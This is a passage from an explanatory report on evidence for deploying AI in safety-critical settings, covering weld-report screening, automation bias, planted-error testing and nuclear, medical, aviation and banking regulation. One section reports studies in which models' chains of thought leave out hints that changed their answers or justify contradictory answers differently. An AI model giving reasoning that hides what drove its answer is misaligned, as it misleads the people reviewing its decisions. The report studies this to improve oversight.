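- **Adequate:** "Clear. The only imperfection reported is 'Undercut 0.3 mm deep over 20 mm, north side.' The limit is 0.5 mm (acceptance criteria, revision C). The other findings are 'Profile even' and 'No cracks or pores found.'"

The inadequate version would be word for word the same if the report described undercut 3 mm deep, so the engineer can't use it to notice the mistake. With the adequate version, the engineer can compare two numbers and see every finding in the report. Ordinary code can confirm that the quotations are genuine and that the model hasn't omitted any findings.

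The table compares five common kinds of explanation for the same decision.

| Kind | Example for weld E31 | What the engineer can verify | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | "Undercut 0.3 mm deep over 20 mm" | The inspector wrote this | Another sentence may describe a defect |
| Shown calculation | 0.3 mm is less than 0.5 mm | The numbers and the comparison | Another rule may also apply |
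| Feature highlights | "even" and "No cracks" marked as the most influential words | The words are in the report | They may not justify the decision |
| Counterfactual | "I would have flagged undercut of 0.6 mm" | The answer changes when someone edits the report and reruns the model | The model may have overlooked something else |
| Stated reasoning | "Shallow undercut rarely weakens a joint" | Any facts and steps it contains | It may leave out what actually decided the answer |

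Highlights are useful for some tasks and misleading for others. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person asks where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer at once. In another example, a film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, which makes its mistake look reasonable.

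Counterfactuals are probably more useful to developers than to engineers reviewing daily reports. If the model's answer changes only when the undercut exceeds 0.9 mm, the model is not applying the 0.5 mm limit. But someone has to edit the report and rerun the model to find this out, because the model's statement about what it would have done could also be wrong.

### Does the stated reasoning give the real cause?

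Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Experiments show that these steps often leave out something that influenced the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation does not necessarily reveal more about what influenced the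 answer.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

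How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and broader judging criteria. A second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same answers. The studies are good evidence that omissions are common, but an assurance case should not quote their rates for a different model and task.

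People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. That may be right, but a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an engineer should not expect a two-sentence justification to include everything that influenced the decision.

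Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that, on standard test questions, reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer "yes" to both "Is weld A longer than weld B?" and "Is weld B longer than weld A?"

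Suppose an inspector adds to a report, "This crew's welds always pass." The remark might lead the model to clear a doubtful weld, and the model's justification might mention only the weld's profile. The company can check whether the remark, or any other suspected trigger, changed the result by deleting it and rerunning the reports. The model's reasoning can still help the company choose what to test.

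### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

In several recent experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answer but did little to help them reject wrong answers, while sources and counterarguments helped more.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with links to sources or when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves.

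*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics and science problems that its participants, who had finished high school, would mostly find too hard to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
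|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and chains of thought persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable to both kinds of explanation, which raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Showing arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

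Explanations made no measurable difference to wrong answers in two other experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction before its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

The other experiment suggests that explanations may lead people to check less, even when they make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, an AI's verdict on each, and two source documents they could open with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. People accepted about 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of written explanation changed this significantly. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of those given the two kinds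 of explanation.

This is a serious limit on Fok and Weld's theory, because an easy check is useful only if people carry it out. The weld company could address this by showing the inspector's full text on the screen, with the relevant sentence marked, instead of linking to it. Warren and colleagues suggest that people in their study looked at the evidence much more often than people in earlier studies partly because it was on the same page.

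Another approach, "evaluative AI", presents evidence for and against several possible answers without recommending one, so people have to weigh the options themselves. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tests this with people reporting illegal online content, who had to identify the relevant legal provision. When the AI was wrong, they lost less accuracy with evaluative AI than with conventional explanations. Wrong answers that were close to the correct one reduced accuracy the most. Similarly, the weld company may find it harder to catch a justification that says "slight undercut" when the report says "deep undercut" than one that describes a different weld.

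The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group had no AI, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone.

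The reasoning did not clearly help the radiologists reject wrong advice. They followed a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for this, but it was not significant in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Lists of five diagnoses did the most harm. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases.

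None of these experiments closely resembles the weld engineers' work. The participants saw many wrong answers in a short session, while an engineer encounters about one wrong clearance for every 1,900 justifications read.

### The arithmetic of human review

The number of misses that remain after review depends on the model's misses and on the share that reviewers catch:

remaining misses = model's misses × (1 − reviewers' catch rate)

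If the model misses 5 of the 500 defect reports a year and engineers catch 70% of those misses, 1.5 go uncaught. If persuasive explanations cut the catch rate to 20%, 4 go uncaught. The system then misses 0.8% of defect reports instead of 0.3%, even though the model has not changed.

A worse model can therefore be part of a safer system. If another model missed ten defect reports but engineers caught 70% of them, three would remain, one fewer than with the better model and the persuasive explanations. The company would still have to reject that model, because it misses 2% and the target is 1%. But when the company chooses between models that meet the target, it should compare the misses left after review.

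Reviewers also reject some correct answers. If engineers questioned 2% of roughly 9,500 correct clearances, they would investigate 190 sound reports a year, or about four a week. That is a modest amount of extra work for catching several defects. If a reviewer never questions a correct answer, they may be accepting every answer.

The fall from 70% to 20% is invented, but real experts have done as badly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

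| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias. Experience reduced the bias but did not prevent it, so the weld company cannot assume that its engineers will catch mistakes just because they are well qualified.

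### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The company can measure how often its engineers catch wrong answers by planting some among the model's real outputs. Medical researchers have used this method with language models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors harmed only the three cases that contained them,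 the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial of a remedy. The researchers again planted errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and randomly divided 72 doctors into two groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings probably helped because they showed doctors which recommendations to check. They would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

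The weld company could plant the 60 failures it has logged in testing, each with the model's original wrong justification. These are better than invented errors, which may be too obvious. Spread over a year, they would make up about one in 160 cleared reports, so engineers would be unlikely to expect the next one. Each should carry a weld number that the software recognises, so that nobody repairs a weld that does not exist.

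If the engineers catch 49 of the 60, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 70% of such errors. The company also has 95% confidence that the model's own miss rate is at most 1%, so it can claim that the whole system misses at most 0.3%. Its confidence in this combined figure is only 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

A smaller test beforehand can show which display works best. Suppose engineers catch 21 of 30 planted errors when they see the full report, but only 6 of 30 when they see the model's justification alone. The company should then stop showing the justification alone, even if the engineers say they find it helpful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people rated one-sided arguments the most helpful kind of explanation, but the people shown them accepted the most wrong answers.

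A planted-error test still has two weaknesses. The model's undiscovered failures may be harder to spot than the logged ones. Engineers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual. The company can keep them reading carefully by planting errors for as long as the system is in use, which would also show whether the catch rate is falling.

### What operators need besides an explanation

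An engineer who suspects a mistake must be able to do something about it. Adelard sets out what an AI system and its operators need:

| Requirement | For the weld engineers |
|---|---|
| Logs | They can see the full report, recent decisions on similar reports, and the test data behind the model's miss rate |
| Means to question a result | They can send any clearance to a colleague without having to prove that it is wrong |
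| Means to correct it | They can change "clear" to "flag", or return the whole system to an earlier version |
| Skill to do the task unaided | They can read a report and decide for themselves whether the weld needs repair |

Adelard distinguishes between suspecting an error and establishing one. It wants operators to challenge the system when they suspect an error, even if an investigation then finds no fault. This depends on management as well as software. If the company measures engineers by the number of reports they process, each challenge counts against the person who raises it.

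Skill is the hardest requirement to maintain. Adelard warns that people who rely too much on AI can lose their skills, and the weld system could have this effect. Engineers read flagged reports in full, but they may rarely have to find a defect in an unflagged one.

The company could give its engineers ten randomly chosen reports a week without the model's answers and have a colleague read the same reports separately. Over a year, that would be 520 reports, about 26 of them describing defects. The engineers would stay in practice, and the company would learn how often they miss a defect when working alone.

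## What evidence do regulators accept in practice?

Regulators already accept models that make mistakes, mainly for narrow tasks where a person or another system can limit the harm. They usually want a measured failure rate, but they rarely treat it as enough. British nuclear operators must also show that they have reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Aircraft makers have to explain how they trained their models, and American regulators have long expected banks to have someone independent look for faults in theirs.

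| | UK nuclear | US medical devices | Aviation | US banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant must show | Risk is as low as reasonably practicable | The device is safe and effective for its stated use | The system meets its safety requirements, and the developer controlled the data and training | The bank understands the model's limits and has had an independent reviewer challenge them |
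| Is a failure rate accepted? | In principle, with other protection around the model | Yes | For less critical functions, with evidence about development | Yes, compared with later results |
| Who approves | The operator makes the case and stays accountable, and the regulator assesses it | The FDA | The aviation authority | The bank |
| AI uses approved | Few, and none through the 2026 sandbox | 1,357 devices by February 2026 | Few, including an agreed method for one cruise-altitude adviser | Banks approve their own |

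### UK nuclear: weld images and waste

British nuclear law mostly sets goals, so there is no fixed list of tests that an AI system must pass. The regulator, ONR, ran a seven-month sandbox, which ended in March 2026, to find out what evidence might be enough. In a sandbox, regulators and operators work through a proposed use before anyone asks for permission. Participants built mock assurance cases around three claims: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them.

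One proposal resembles the weld-report example. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering AI that inspects radiographs, images made by passing radiation through a weld. One model would find defects and a second would decide which need action. A radiographer would then review every image with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the rest.

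According to ONR, the target is to detect 90% of actionable defects at 95% confidence, the current industry standard. Under the zero-failure rule, detecting all of 29 randomly chosen defects would be enough to support a claim that the models meet this target. The fictional weld company needs 299 defects because its target allows only one miss in 100.

If the radiographer checked a random 5% of the cleared images, the sample would include, on average, only one in 20 of the missed defects. Sampling can reveal that the miss rate has risen, but most of the protection has to come from elsewhere. ONR describes the models as part of a system with several independent layers of protection, all of which would have to fail before harm occurred.

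The developers train and test these models only on images that contain defects. Nuclear manufacturing produces few defects, so it makes sense to collect them deliberately. But a test without sound welds cannot measure how often the models raise a false alarm. ONR expects developers to balance missed defects against false alarms, which requires measuring both.

The other proposals come from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites. In one, a model watches video of falling drops of radioactive sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage skip. The preliminary target is to judge at least two drops correctly in every set of three. This is stricter than it sounds. If a model judged each drop correctly 80% of the time, independently, the share of sets with at least two correct judgments would be:

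3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

One set in ten would fall short. The model would need to be right on about 94% of single drops to succeed in 99% of sets.

Another model would sort waste by visually identifying particular items. It detects about 80% of them, while the current manual process has sent no items to the wrong place. A gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the model picks out. As ONR describes it, this check would catch false alarms but not missed items. The aim is to sort faster without losing accuracy, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million. To meet that aim, the operator would need either a much better model or a further check on the rest of the waste.

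ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing rules. This finding is encouraging but limited, because the safety of each system will depend on its detailed design, and nobody has yet applied for approval based on the sandbox. The proposals also use narrow models, each of which does a single task, learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it goes into use. ONR notes that people can check such a model's results more easily than those of a general-purpose generative model.

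ONR is more cautious in its summary of Adelard's research. It says researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. It adds that good system design may make an adequate case possible in some applications. This is consistent with the sandbox, where other steps in the work partly limited the harm from a model's mistakes.

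### Adelard's four stages

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), completed for ONR in March, recommends starting with the uses that carry the least risk:

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal direct effect on safety | Predicting which parts need maintenance |
| Some effect on safety, with harm limited by the rest of the system | Shutting down equipment, with a conventional system as backup |
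| Some effect on safety, hard to monitor, but with tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler decision tree can veto |
| Critical to safety, under tight restrictions | Only where the operator can show that using AI keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable |

Adelard grades the risk of a use by how much a failure would affect safety and whether anyone would notice. A failure with a minor effect on safety counts as low risk if monitors can easily detect it, and medium risk if they can't. By this standard, a plausible but wrong justification for clearing a weld is worse than an error message, even if both leave the same weld unrepaired for a day.

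Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this grading because it may be very hard to estimate, especially for inputs unlike the training data. The 90% detection target in the sandbox is consistent with this because it concerns familiar kinds of radiograph, for which a test can measure how often a model misses defects. The test cannot measure how often the model will meet unfamiliar kinds, so the operator needs protection against them as well as a good test result.

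The industry is still early in the first of Adelard's three phases, which is mostly research. Adelard places the first accepted systems, for uses that need only low reliability, in a second phase lasting one to five years, and control-room systems in a third phase lasting three to ten years. It says the pace will depend on how much the industry wants AI.

### Medicine: many devices and unfinished guidance

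Medical regulators have approved far more AI than nuclear regulators have. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by February 2026, up from 950 in August 2024, according to Reuters figures cited by IntuitionLabs. Most of these devices reach the American market through clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. Lee and colleagues describe this comparative argument, which depends on the evidence for the older device.

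The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of a device, and what the maker should put in its application (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the main expectations for makers: describe the model's architecture openly, test the model on representative groups of patients, address bias early, and watch for drift after release.

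The guidance was still a draft when *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reviewed it in May 2026. FDA has put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish if resources allow. Device makers therefore had final guidance on getting advance approval for later changes, but only draft guidance on the evidence for the original device.

The draft applies to any device with an AI function, so it would cover a generative model that counts as a medical device. But a maker can score a marked area on a scan much more easily than a paragraph of advice, which may be correct except for one dangerous omission. The B-list has no separate item on generative AI. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative devices in November 2024 and generative devices for mental health a year later, but such committees only advise the agency.

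### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden that compared radiologists who used AI with the usual arrangement of two radiologists without it. The trial measured how well doctors did when they used the model, which the model's error rate on a set of scans does not show.

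In the trial, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them.

The two results are easier to compare as numbers of women. Researchers calculate the detection rate by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the group without AI has 100 cancers in total. The trial's percentages then give roughly these figures:

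| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 74 | 95 |
| Interval cancers | 26 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 118 |

Screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only three fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the other 18 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, when treatment might be harder. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The detection rate counts both groups alike, so longer follow-up would be more informative than a higher detection rate.

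The trial is still much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. If radiologists sometimes followed a wrong suggestion, as they did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial's totals already include the cancers they missed as a result. The trial also supports an efficiency claim, since interim results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer's January 2026 report.

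The result applies to the whole arrangement in the trial. A hospital that used the same software with less experienced radiologists, or let the AI clear scans without a radiologist, would need further evidence before relying on the 80.5% figure.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has allowed an AI system to make a decision that normally belongs to a doctor. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, software from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how oversight loosens in stages:

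1. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. They review the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. They then check a weekly sample.

If the physicians find no errors in 100 cases, the error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If they find none in 500, that limit falls to about 0.6%. A system that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 500.

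These limits cover only the errors that physicians recognise. A physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept a plausible mistake, as the doctors in the planted-error trials often did. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, for example if the company begins advertising to a younger group. From the 101st patient onwards, the review can find a wrong prescription but can't stop the patient from receiving it.

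The short list of treatments is therefore an important part of the safety argument, because it limits the harm a wrong choice can do. An error rate of 0.6%, or about one patient in 170, may be tolerable for a skin cream but would be far too high if a wrong choice could kill the patient.

ONR, the nuclear regulator, similarly advises operators to use stricter controls while they are uncertain about a model's reliability, and to relax them only when experience shows that some are unnecessary. The Utah pilot is unusual in fixing the numbers of patients in advance, which makes it harder to loosen oversight after only a few good weeks. An assessor would also want to know how many errors would stop the pilot.

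### Aviation: how the developer trained the model

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). Developers of the most critical software must run tests that exercise every part of the code. This does not work for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that every part of the network contributes to every answer, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

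The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer must show that the training and test data suit the conditions of use, and record how it produced each version of the model. It must also give a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data. Finally, it must show that the model still works properly on the aircraft's computers, which are less powerful than those used for training.

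EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from levels A to D. An advisory system that always leaves the decision to the pilot could still cause serious harm if its advice were wrong at a critical moment.

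In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. The proposed requirements cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative AI for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit these general requirements into the rules for each part of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements, according to Ryan (2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

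In June 2026, EASA published a more exploratory document, the draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Comments were open until 12 August. The draft gives developers an idea of future requirements, but it does not mean that EASA is ready to approve an aircraft that flies itself with a learned model.

For its first approvals, EASA will accept only models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, and none at levels A or B. The weld company's language model would not qualify even for a minor role on an aircraft. The company cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the model, so it could not provide the required evidence about learning, however few defects the model missed.

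### The joint standard and the American approach

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. If the European and US authorities both accept it, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for both. The first version covers only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed what evidence would be enough for the two higher levels. In 2025 the group expected to publish it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and guidance on use cases should follow in June 2027.

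The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead of a general standard. Its first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins described the network, its training data, its conditions of use and its test results. The FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules at level D. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account, but it describes a formal agreement with the regulator.

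The altitude adviser is also unusually easy to test. Its network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power, so Collins can use the slower algorithm to calculate the right answer for a very large number of test cases. The weld company has no such algorithm and must pay two engineers to label each report.

The FAA is concerned that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. They must also show that their data cover all valid inputs. EASA has been more worried about whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rules.

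The FAA's objection is persuasive when the target is modest enough for tests to support. A developer can follow every step of a good training process and still produce a model that misses one defect in ten. Evidence about development matters more at levels A and B, where the tolerable failure rates are too low for any practical test to measure. But the working group has not agreed what evidence would be enough there, so the exclusion is reasonable.

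### Banking: paying someone to disagree

American banks have long used models that they know will sometimes be wrong, for example to decide who gets a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance on model risk, usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies adopted it too, according to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026).

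Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which people who understand a model but have no stake in it examine its assumptions and limits, and have enough authority to get it changed. The bank also compares the model's predictions with what later happens, which is called outcomes analysis.

Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, the total would usually fall within about 28 of the prediction, so a reviewer should not attribute the gap to chance. But a recession can make many borrowers default together, so the reviewer also has to ask whether the model was wrong about these borrowers or the economy changed after the bank built the model. These problems need different remedies, and a single failure rate would not distinguish them.

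Under this system, a bank usually approves its own models, and government examiners review how well it manages them. This is a useful precedent for AI because it assumes that a model has errors and makes someone responsible for finding them. That person is better placed to find errors than an outside assessor who sees only the finished argument, but may be reluctant to block a model that the bank's managers want.

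On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance and withdrew their own earlier versions. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the 1997 credit-scoring guidance among the withdrawn documents. The new guidance puts more emphasis on adapting model risk management to each bank's size and risks. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

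The revised guidance is also explicitly optional. The FDIC stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A bank still has a financial reason to challenge a lending model, because it loses money on bad loans. The financial reason is weaker when a model's mistakes mostly harm other people, such as customers it wrongly refuses or workers beneath a badly inspected weld.

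The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to the excluded tools, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, and the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. A bank can therefore follow specific guidance for a neural network that scores loan applications, but has to work out its own approach for a language model that answers customers.

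### Where the sectors agree and conflict

The safety regulators prefer models that stay fixed in use. Both aviation authorities are starting with models that are no longer learning, and the nuclear sandbox considered only models of this kind. In medicine, the FDA allows planned changes only after reviewing the plan.

Regulators also approve particular uses. ONR advises operators to reassess a system before moving it to a different task, even a similar one. A regulator can ban one use and still allow the rest, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not city streets. For the weld company, permission to screen inspection reports would not cover approving repairs.

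The most important disagreement between regulators is over how much credit a developer should get for safeguards around the model. In the nuclear sandbox, later steps could catch some of the models' mistakes, and ONR accepts that this reduces how much safety depends on the AI. EASA will not lower the level of assurance for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. But it might not require an organisation to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is fit for its task) if someone fully and independently checks the tool's outputs.

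ONR's approach is reasonable if the operator has measured how many mistakes the later steps catch. Without that measurement, EASA's stricter rule is safer, because a second layer may fail on the same cases as the first. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a realistic role, training and a way to override the system.

The sectors would therefore treat the weld model differently. A nuclear operator could argue for it in a safety case that included the engineers' measured catch rate and the fixed check for long cracks. EASA would exclude it for now. A bank would have an independent reviewer challenge it, and the bank would then decide for itself without specific guidance from regulators.

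The weld company could also copy the Swedish trial, with engineers using the model on half the defect reports and working alone on the rest, but this would take more than nine years. Serious misses are rare, so the company would need about 2,300 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 1% and 2%, and it receives only 500 reports a year. The supplier would probably have withdrawn the model long before the trial ended.
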